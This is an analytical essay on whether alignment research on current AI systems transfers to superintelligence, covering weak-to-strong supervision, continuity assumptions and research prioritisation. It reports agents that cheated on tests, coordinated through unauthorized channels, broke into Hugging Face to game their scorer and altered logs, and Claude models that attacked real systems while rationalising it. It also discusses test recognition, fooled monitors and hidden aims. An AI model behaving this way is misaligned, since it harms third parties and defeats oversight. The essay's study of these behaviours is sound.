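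MIRI used chess to illustrate how theory could help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches every possible continuation. No computer can complete that search, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. MIRI hoped theory could do the same for general intelligence. It later renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and explained that it had chosen formal theory because so little was known about how future systems would work.

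Taylor and colleagues (2016) later made the agenda more concrete with eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, including how to avoid large side effects when a system's objective is slightly wrong.

But by 2022 Yudkowsky had given up hope that research would succeed in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy of "death with dignity" on April 1 of that year. The post was ostensibly a joke, but in it he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". If a method has to work the first time and nobody is close to having one, the only way left to avoid failure is not to build superintelligence. MIRI now works largely on persuading the public and policymakers of this, and its 2025 fundraising post listed both Yudkowsky and Soares as members of a communications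 team of about seven.

### Starting before anyone knows

Even someone who doubts that superintelligence is feasible might want the research to begin early. Benya Fallenstein made this case to Marquart (2017) in *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, saying that superintelligence might be decades away but that the more time researchers have to prepare, the better.

Suppose the research takes 20 years, and clear evidence that superintelligence is feasible appears only five years before it arrives.

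| Superintelligence arrives | Research starts in 2027 | Research starts when the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | Ready in 2047, 10 years late | Ready in 2052, 15 years late |
| 2052 | Ready in 2047, 5 years early | Ready in 2067, 15 years late |
| 2067 | Ready in 2047, 20 years early | Ready in 2082, 15 years late |

If researchers wait for a warning before they start, they will finish too late whenever the research takes longer than the time between the warning and the arrival of superintelligence, however distant that arrival is. Research that starts in 2027 would finish in time for the two later arrival dates. To finish by the earliest date, it had to start by 2017, so it can now be ready in time only if the research goes faster or superintelligence arrives later.

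The example may overstate the value of early research, because it assumes that researchers can do all the work before they know what the systems will be like. Suppose they can do only 12 of the 20 years' work in advance. For both later dates, they would then have eight years of work left when the evidence appeared. They would finish three years late, which is still much better than 15.

The example also assumes that research goes at a constant speed. If AI made research four times as fast during the five years of warning, researchers who had waited could still do all 20 years' work in time. Kraus considers help from AI perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI system able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus replies that it is hard to rule out systems capable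 enough to produce useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that people should understand a task before they hand it over. AI systems that can settle famous open problems in mathematics might also make quick progress on MIRI's formal problems, if people could state those problems precisely. Much of the agenda was an attempt to state them precisely, so AI assistance may be a reason to do some of the theory early rather than wait.

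Nobody knows whether the research would take two years, 20, or a hundred. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought it wiser to start early than to try to produce all the theory at the last minute. Their argument is persuasive if the early work takes few resources and has a reasonable chance of applying to the systems people eventually build.

### Whether there has to be a sharp break

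Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* think its argument that we get only one attempt assumes that AI will suddenly become dangerous. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could defeat humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book is weakest where it suggests that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this.

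Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gives the most detailed version in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He describes a long series of Bobs who start as interns, then manage teams, and might one day run a real town and then a province. Barak finds it very unlikely that every Bob would seem perfectly helpful until someone made them dictators of the world. He expects failures to grow in size, giving people many chances to learn, though he accepts that people might waste all of them.

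In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that AI ability has thresholds, but that their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. They argue that however gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and researchers will have tested their methods only on weaker ones.

They are right, but how much it matters depends on how different the first dangerous system is from the last safe one. One participant in the discussion of Barak's review points out that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia.

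An analogy that Yudkowsky and Soares take from physics illustrates both sides. Newton's mechanics passed an enormous number of tests, but would give wrong answers to anyone using it to send a package to another star at close to the speed of light. However, the error grows gradually with speed. Newton's formula gives a kinetic energy that is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, 19% too low at half, and 69% too low at nine-tenths. Anyone who could run tests at half the speed of light would discover the problem before sending the package.

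Unlike a fast-moving object, however, an AI system might hide such errors. Another participant in the discussion imagines that systems above some level of ability can reliably conceal hostile aims, but that only much more capable ones could take over. Researchers would see failures in the weaker systems and then see them disappear. This would look like success, but their methods would still be untested on systems that could hide their aims. *Continuity assumptions* suggests, more hopefully, that gradual progress might first produce systems that try to deceive people and are bad at it.

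Barak doubts that AI systems could conceal their aims for long. A system would have to hide its aims perfectly while making mistakes at everything else, and it would have to care enough about later systems to wait for them. With many copies from several companies in use, some would probably reveal their aims. This makes long concealment less likely, but researchers might still have few examples to study, and companies might train systems to stop showing known failures without removing the cause.

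### Whether the theory described the wrong machines

Soares and Fallenstein mostly analyzed idealized agents with explicit goals, but the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks that learn from huge amounts of human writing. Collier complains that the book misses the chance to explain why MIRI's outlook still holds now that people know so much more about AI (discussed in Vaniver, 2025).

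Soares and Fallenstein worried that a system learning human values from examples of happy people might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and start building mechanical ones. Models have since become much better at understanding what people mean. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human data produces something that understands human values "fairly innately".

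But Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. So the success of language models removes one obstacle in the 2014 agenda, getting a system to understand a goal, but not the obstacle of getting it to pursue that goal.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue less from ideal agents than from how developers build current systems. They describe AI as "grown, not crafted", because engineers choose the training process but don't write the resulting program and can't tell what it will do by reading it. On this view, the move to neural networks makes the problem worse.

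This is a reasonable answer, but the missing theory is then about which goals training produces, and researchers can study that in existing systems. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with the computer game CoinRun, in which an AI agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and rarely collected it. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same behavior and earned the same reward. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this fault in a superintelligence, and it appeared here in an agent far too weak to threaten anyone.

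*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that if their theory of machine learning makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, nobody has grounds to believe its predictions about superintelligence. This objection doesn't affect the argument that there will be only one attempt, which is about the limits of testing and would hold under almost any theory of machine learning. It is stronger against their confidence that training will produce alien goals, because experiments like the one with CoinRun can test part of that claim now. In the discussion of Barak's review, one participant said they would change their expectations if current models almost never failed safety tests within the models' abilities. Another objected that researchers who aim for zero failures may mistake a falling failure rate for a solution.

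## Whether findings from current systems carry over to far more capable ones

Every alignment experiment so far has used AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence. How much researchers can learn about superintelligence from these experiments depends on how well the findings and methods transfer to much more capable systems.

People who agree about current systems can disagree about whether findings from them apply to far more capable ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum post objected that current systems already provide evidence about the hard parts of the problem, since they show that intelligence doesn't have to look like ruthless optimization.

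### What transfer requires

A result is likely to carry over if three things stay roughly the same:

- How developers train the system. Critics already doubt how much of MIRI's 2014 agenda applies to neural networks, and another change of method could make research on today's networks just as hard to apply.
- Why the system fails. Two models may both cheat on a test, one because its training accidentally rewarded cheating and the other because it is hiding an aim of its own. Fixing the rewards would probably stop the accidental cheat, but might only teach the other model to be careful.
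- Whether people can judge the system's work. Researchers know that a method has improved a model's answers because they can check the answers.

Not every finding needs all three conditions. A discovery about how rewards shape a network's goals could hold even for a system whose work nobody could judge, but a training method that depends on human ratings would stop working once those ratings became unreliable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people will get only one attempt, a mistake about any of them could be fatal.

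### A weak model supervising a strong one

Researchers can't yet test how well people would supervise a superhuman AI, but they can put a weak AI in charge of a stronger one. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of many follow-ups, describes the usual procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to some task. This is the supervisor.
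2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which shows what the large model can do with good supervision.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%. The gap is 20 points and the student has recovered 15 of them, so the PGR is 75%. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would also score 60%, so its PGR would be zero.

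In the original experiments, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a much weaker supervisor, a model at about the level of GPT-2. The students consistently did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues improved most of the results by changing the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers. If a small model can bring out the abilities of a much larger one, people might be able to do the same with a superintelligence.

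But the share recovered (PGR) depends on how far apart the two models are. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a high PGR when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling, and a steady fall as the gap widened. With a weaker supervisor, the student therefore starts from a lower baseline and recovers a smaller share of the gap. For example, with a ceiling of 80%, a supervisor at 70% and a PGR of 80% would produce a student at 78%, while a supervisor at 40% and a PGR of 30% would produce one at 52%. The gap between people and a superintelligence could be far wider than any in these experiments.

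### Why the student can do better

It seems odd that a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes complementary knowledge as an explanation. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the supervisor can answer 70 and the student 60. If 45 of those questions are the same, they can answer 85 between them, which leaves room for the student to reach 75%. If the supervisor can already answer all 60 of the student's questions, they can answer only 70 between them.

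People would know very little that a superintelligence didn't, so their supervision would have to help mainly by directing knowledge it already had. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of this case. The student learns the supervised task from the weak labels and surpasses the supervisor by keeping abilities on other tasks that the supervisor lacks. Its error on the supervised task has a floor, which is roughly the largest of three quantities. Two are errors in the supervisor, and the third is how much of what the student generates is unrelated to the task. If they were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the floor would be about 0.05, however capable the student was.

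In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) also trace the main limits to the supervisor's errors and the training objective. They conclude that the supervisor has to handle new examples well and be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. Too much training can make the student perform worse, because it comes to rely on the supervisor's labels.

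Yao and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for tasks with numerical answers. Under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, several proofs of this kind assume that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning it can also learn any blend of two of them. Real networks may not satisfy this assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the student's training worked as intended, so it doesn't cover a student that disagrees with its supervisor because it has a different aim.

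Even a very high PGR (performance gap recovered) would leave doubts about whether the result carries over to superintelligence. GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing relevant to its tasks, so the right answers were probably easy to elicit. Nobody has written down how to do things that only a superintelligence could do. People may also make different mistakes from those a small model makes. If human judges consistently approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, a capable student model could learn to give the answers they approve of instead of true ones.

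The measure depends on correct answers, both to set the ceiling and to score the student. If a superintelligence were working on problems that nobody else could solve, people would have to rely on the method without being able to calculate how well it was working. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests combining several specialized supervisors, which might narrow the gap but would not supply the missing answers.

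### The Hugging Face break-in

Experiments like these are proxies for a future problem. Other evidence comes from failures that theorists predicted for advanced AI and that have since occurred in current systems.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the trouble started when an agent concluded that it couldn't solve its exercise honestly and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used the board to help each other cheat.

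The agents found a general way to get the answers within four hours. But they wrongly thought an automatic scorer might disqualify them for cheating, so they put much of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, and some tried to alter records of what they had done. Even so, the investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

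Older work on alignment describes the same broad pattern. Like the CoastRunners agent, these agents pursued a score in a way their designers never intended, but they also sought access they weren't permitted to have and interfered with the system judging them. One reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong remarked that people had predicted such behavior long ago, though not the details of the agents' reasoning.

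At least some theory written before these systems existed described them fairly well. The incident is much weaker evidence for the prediction that AI will develop alien goals, because the agents' goal was apparently to do well on a test.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which a Claude model doing a hacking exercise attacked real systems. The model had been told it had no internet access, but it did because the test environment was set up incorrectly.

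The models dealt with the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't, and published malicious software that real systems installed.

To test whether that stated belief explained the behavior, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs with different evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when they added clues that its attack was unauthorized. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had no meaningful effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first accepted the models' explanation that they thought the targets were simulated. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning,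 in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It had already seen milder forms of both problems in earlier tests. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. This is moderately good evidence that findings carry over, because the milder behavior was some indication of the kind of failure that followed. But it did not show how severe the failure would be, and Anthropic's pre-release tests missed it.

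The Mythos 5 incident also shows how human judgment can fail indirectly. Anthropic tested a new monitor, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI to read transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and readers on LessWrong noted that the AI tended to sympathize with the agents it was examining. If people increasingly depend on AI to report what other AI systems have done, they may lose the ability to judge the results long before superintelligence arrives.

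### Whether the causes would carry over

To predict what a more capable model will do, researchers need to know both what a current model did and why. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into the motives behind such behavior and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

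The agents in the Hugging Face case may have cheated because many of the exercises had no honest solution. METR estimated that agents could not exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. If impossible tasks encourage cheating, the finding could easily carry over to more capable systems, since developers will probably keep giving them tasks at the limit of their abilities. Developers could test this explanation by removing the impossible tasks and seeing whether agents cheat less.

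METR's investigators couldn't run that experiment on the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The investigation also covered only one week, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning and found no definitive one. It did find that more alignment training made biased reasoning less common in a test that wasn't part of the training. This finding is useful even without a full explanation. But because the cause is unknown, nobody can check whether it is also present in a much more capable model, which makes the finding a weaker basis for predicting what that model will do.

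### Models that recognize tests

When Anthropic recreated parts of these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one test. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. The newer models may have been better at recognizing a test, so the real improvement may be smaller than these rates suggest.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which it had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better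 because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. In Anthropic's automated behavior tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognition of a test appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). An AI judge produced these figures by scoring evidence about the models' internal activity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports more signs of test recognition than before.

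Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of situations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 32% of tests, researchers will see bad behavior in 6.8% of tests. If a later model has the same tendency but recognizes 43%, they will see it in 5.7%. The measured failure rate will have fallen by about a sixth, even though the later model is no safer in ordinary use.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model might act recklessly in a simulation but carefully elsewhere. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether recognition makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to infer from a test result how even the same model would behave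 in ordinary use, let alone how a superintelligence would.

### When low risk depends on limited ability

AI companies already use findings from earlier models to judge whether their newest ones are safe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models is evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

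METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that none of the conclusions changed.

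Safety that depends on limited ability can't carry over to a superintelligence, which by definition wouldn't have those limits. It may not even last for the next few generations of models. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Without good measurements, researchers can't tell when a model's limits stop being a reason for confidence in its safety.

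Evidence that current models fail in some way should generally carry over to superintelligence better than evidence that they don't. If a training method produces a model that cheats, a more capable model from the same method may well cheat too unless developers change something. But a model that doesn't cheat may have learned not to, or it may have been unable to find a way. In Transformer's article on the state of alignment, the researcher Jan Leike says that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

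### Jumps between releases

Findings from current systems could still carry over reliably to far more capable ones if researchers could check them on a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last. A method that worked on one model might need a small correction for the next, and the corrected method could then work on the one after that.

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could remove this opportunity by making each new release much more capable than the last. Suppose AI has to become a thousand times as capable, by some measure, before it is dangerous. If each release doubles its ability, the tenth release crosses that level, and researchers can study nine intermediate systems first. If each release multiplies its ability by ten, they can study only two. A company might have intermediate systems it never releases, but outsiders would learn nothing from those.

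Researchers also need time to study each system. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. With a new generation every month, that model would have been seven generations old by then. Ord points out that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. They would then fail for a reason that didn't exist in earlier systems, even if training methods had stayed the same.

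Soares expects another kind of break, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks that when a system becomes generally capable, its alignment will not carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do, and many of the properties that had kept it aligned will stop holding. Language models have become far more capable without an obvious break like this. Soares can reply that the turn hasn't come yet, but that reply is testable only if someone states roughly what level of ability should produce the turn.

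### What would raise or lower confidence

Several kinds of evidence could change how much weight findings from current systems deserve.

| Evidence | More confidence in transfer | Less confidence in transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | The share of the gap recovered stays high as the gap widens, even on problems that people have never solved | The share keeps falling towards zero |
| New failures | Milder forms appear in earlier models, and researchers predict how severe they will become | Severe failures appear with no earlier sign |
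| Causes | Changing one part of training removes a failure in both small and large models | The same change works in small models and does nothing in large ones |
| Test recognition | Models behave the same way whether or not they recognize a test | Behavior in tests and in real use grows further apart |
| Human judgment | Reviewers reliably find errors that researchers have planted in work beyond their own ability | Reviewers miss the errors, or depend on AI that misses them too |

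The table omits low failure rates because they have too many possible explanations. A model may be well aligned, unable to do harm, or good at recognizing tests. To tell these apart, researchers would need to show that the model could cause the harm if it tried, and that it refrains even when it sees no sign of a test.

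## How research on current systems can stay open to superintelligence

Nobody yet knows which findings about current AI systems will hold for far more capable ones, but researchers can still choose projects that would help people now and also be useful if superintelligence arrived. Since 2016, several have argued that a single agenda can do both. This is easy to agree with in general, but it is harder to say how such an agenda would differ in practice from ordinary research on current systems.

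### Problems that grow with the system

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately set superintelligence aside. They thought that extreme scenarios led to needless speculation, and they wanted problems that researchers could experiment on straight away. They illustrated five of these with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it.
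- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- It should throw away candy wrappers but keep a lost phone, and nobody has time to check every item.
- It learns by trying things, and one of the things it might try is putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It moves from the office to a factory, where its old habits are dangerous.

These problems don't require a superintelligent robot, but Amodei and colleagues expected them to matter more as systems became more capable and acted with less supervision. They thought this work would help with both short-term and long-term risks.

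An example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how reasoning about a simple agent can expose a mistake before agents are powerful enough to make it far more serious. A designer might try to limit accidents by penalizing an agent for having influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, roughly the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could transmit to its environment. Suppose an agent has a button that cuts the power to a million homes. Because the agent can only press it or not, the button counts as one bit. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, although it affects only a notebook. A designer who minimized empowerment might therefore take away the notebook and leave the button.

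The approach's account of accidents is narrow because it classifies them by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what this classification leaves out. In LaCroix's policing example, much of the trouble comes from who chose the objective and who could examine the software.

Paul Christiano, who helped write the 2016 paper, made a more direct case later that year, urging researchers to concentrate on "prosaic" AI, meaning systems as capable as people that developers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. If it happened, he argued, researchers would already know roughly what kind of system they had to align, so they had no reason to wait to start.

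Research would be more efficient once people knew the details of the design, but Christiano argued that the gain is limited. If researchers work now on the most likely design, and it has a one-in-four chance of being the one that people build, waiting would make their work at most four times as efficient. That is a large loss of efficiency, but if time is short, it may be better than having nothing ready. The argument is much weaker if there are hundreds of equally likely designs, because waiting could then make the work hundreds of times as efficient.

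Some researchers at MIRI thought nobody could align prosaic AI. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that strong evidence that this problem is unsolvable would also be valuable, because people would then know they had to cooperate to avoid building such a system.

### One account for biased software and superintelligence

The idea of a shared agenda later spread beyond technical research. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that researchers working on AI's present problems and those worried about its distant future were wrong to see their subjects as unconnected. The long-term researchers should care about present work because the policies and collaborations it produces could affect what happens later. The near-term researchers could use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency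 plans.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) covers current systems and superintelligence in a single account. It counts software that makes racially biased parole recommendations as misaligned, along with a superintelligence that has a harmful objective. It also discusses an idea, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of making an agent uncertain about its own objective so that it has a reason to consult people and let them switch it off. This might help with systems at any level of ability.

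Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 90% chance of benefiting its user by 10 units and a 10% chance of harming them by 20. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it first asks a person who always judges correctly, that person will stop the plan if it would be harmful, which raises the average to 9.

If the person still catches every harmful plan but mistakenly rejects 30% of the good ones, asking is worth only 6.3, and the agent does better by going ahead without asking. This happens once the person rejects more than about 22% of good plans. The owner of a household robot may well reject fewer than that, but someone overseeing a superintelligence might reject more, so the method could work for years and then fail on superintelligent systems, where failure matters most.

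Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that although a safety technique that generalizes to more powerful AI is valuable, one that works now and fails later can give people a false sense of security. They see the question of which techniques will generalize as an important source of research problems. In the example, a researcher could measure how often human judges reject good plans, and check whether the rate rises as the plans get harder to understand. This would be useful for ordinary assistants and would give some warning of when the method will stop working.

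Other projects are worth doing however AI develops. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) calls for researchers to repeat the key experiments behind theories of human values, because several sciences have a poor record of reproducing results. A system that learned human values from mistaken psychology could go wrong at any level of ability.

Gabriel and Ghazavi accept that technical problems in current systems may grow with the systems' power, but they don't want these problems to overshadow the choice of values. Most technical work is about one person instructing one agent. Even a complete solution to that problem would leave open how a system should treat millions of people who disagree.

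### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

People often describe research on current systems as near-term and research on superintelligence as long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used these words for several different things, sometimes within a single definition. They proposed four separate scales:

- Capabilities: whether the research is about current AI or much more advanced AI.
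- Impacts: whether it is about immediate effects on society or effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or mainly the very largest.

Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to neglected research on the lasting effects of existing AI. Biased software might entrench inequality in ways that are hard to reverse, and products that need a lot of personal data might permanently change people's expectations of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their work in this area.

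METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments both used existing models, so either could count as near-term, but they look quite different on the four scales.

| Scale | Hugging Face investigation | Weak-to-strong experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current agents | Current models that stand in for people and superhuman AI |
| Impacts | An attack that had just happened | Supervision of systems that don't exist yet |
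| Certainty | High about what the agents did, lower about why | Low, because nobody knows how good the stand-ins are |
| Extremity | Limited harm this time, possibly much more from later agents | Catastrophe if supervision fails |

Others might place the projects differently, but they would at least know what they disagreed about. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute in which this wasn't clear. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom that superintelligence was no threat, and cited a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

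The computer scientist Andrew Ng had a similar doubt. He said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has even set foot. The comparison was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now. Researchers still have no superintelligence to examine, but they can now study systems that cheat on tests and recognize when someone is evaluating them.

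### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Researchers can leave superintelligence out of a plan and still be open to it if they state their assumptions and what would show those assumptions to be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is unusually explicit about both. Google DeepMind designed the plan for systems that do at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

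The plan assumes that developers will keep using the current approach, which combines learning and search with ever more computing power and data. The paper considers two ways this could be wrong. If progress stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also becomes smaller. It would be much more serious if developers switched to a different approach. Many of the plans would then no longer be appropriate, and Google DeepMind would have to start rethinking them.

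The continuity assumption is that AI's general ability won't make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. This is more precise than the everyday idea that progress is gradual, and it puts no limit on how fast ability can rise from one month to the next.

Suppose ability rises by one level whenever the inputs grow tenfold. Researchers have a year to study each level if that growth takes a year, but only a month if AI takes over the research and the inputs grow tenfold every month. The assumed link between ability and inputs holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that people will have enough time. Google DeepMind answers that AI would have to speed up safety research as well.

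The plan can also survive some jumps in ability, as long as no model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step. Surprises must also be rare enough for people to deal with them, and each must affect only a narrow ability. The plan would fail if a system suddenly became much better at nearly everything.

The evidence for continuity is fairly good. One study that the paper cites predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold, which leaves room for an unpleasant surprise. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Jumps are more common on individual tasks, but the paper found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90%. In the two it describes, computing power grew about tenfold or more.

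Some apparent jumps come from how people score a test. For example, a test may require a model to get all ten steps of a task right.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Measuring only finished tasks would show almost no progress and then a sudden leap, even though measuring single steps would show steady progress. The paper acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring. People usually care about the finished task, and they may not work out which smoother measure to watch until after the leap. If the ten steps make up a cyberattack, the attack is just as harmful even if the model learned to do it gradually.

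The assumption is also hard to check because research effort is one of the inputs and nobody measures it well. If a model turned out to be far better than expected, its developer could always say that automated research had contributed more than anyone realized. For a fair test, the developer would have to record before training how much ability it expects from a given increase in each input. This forecast would also have to allow for improvements made after release. The paper warns that outsiders could discover a technique that suddenly makes a widely used model much more capable.

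### How to divide the effort

A funder with a limited budget still has to decide how much of it to spend on superintelligence. In a simple model of this decision, research has logarithmic returns. Each doubling of effort adds the same value, so going from 10 researchers to 20 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200.

Let *x* be the effort on present problems and *y* the effort on superintelligence. If present problems have a weight of 1 and superintelligence has a weight of *w*, the funder wants to make

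log x + w log y

as large as possible without exceeding the budget. A little more effort adds value at a rate of 1/*x* for present problems and *w*/*y* for superintelligence. If one rate were higher, the funder could gain by moving people to that problem. The best split makes the rates equal, so *y* = *wx*, which means that the funder divides the effort in proportion to the weights.

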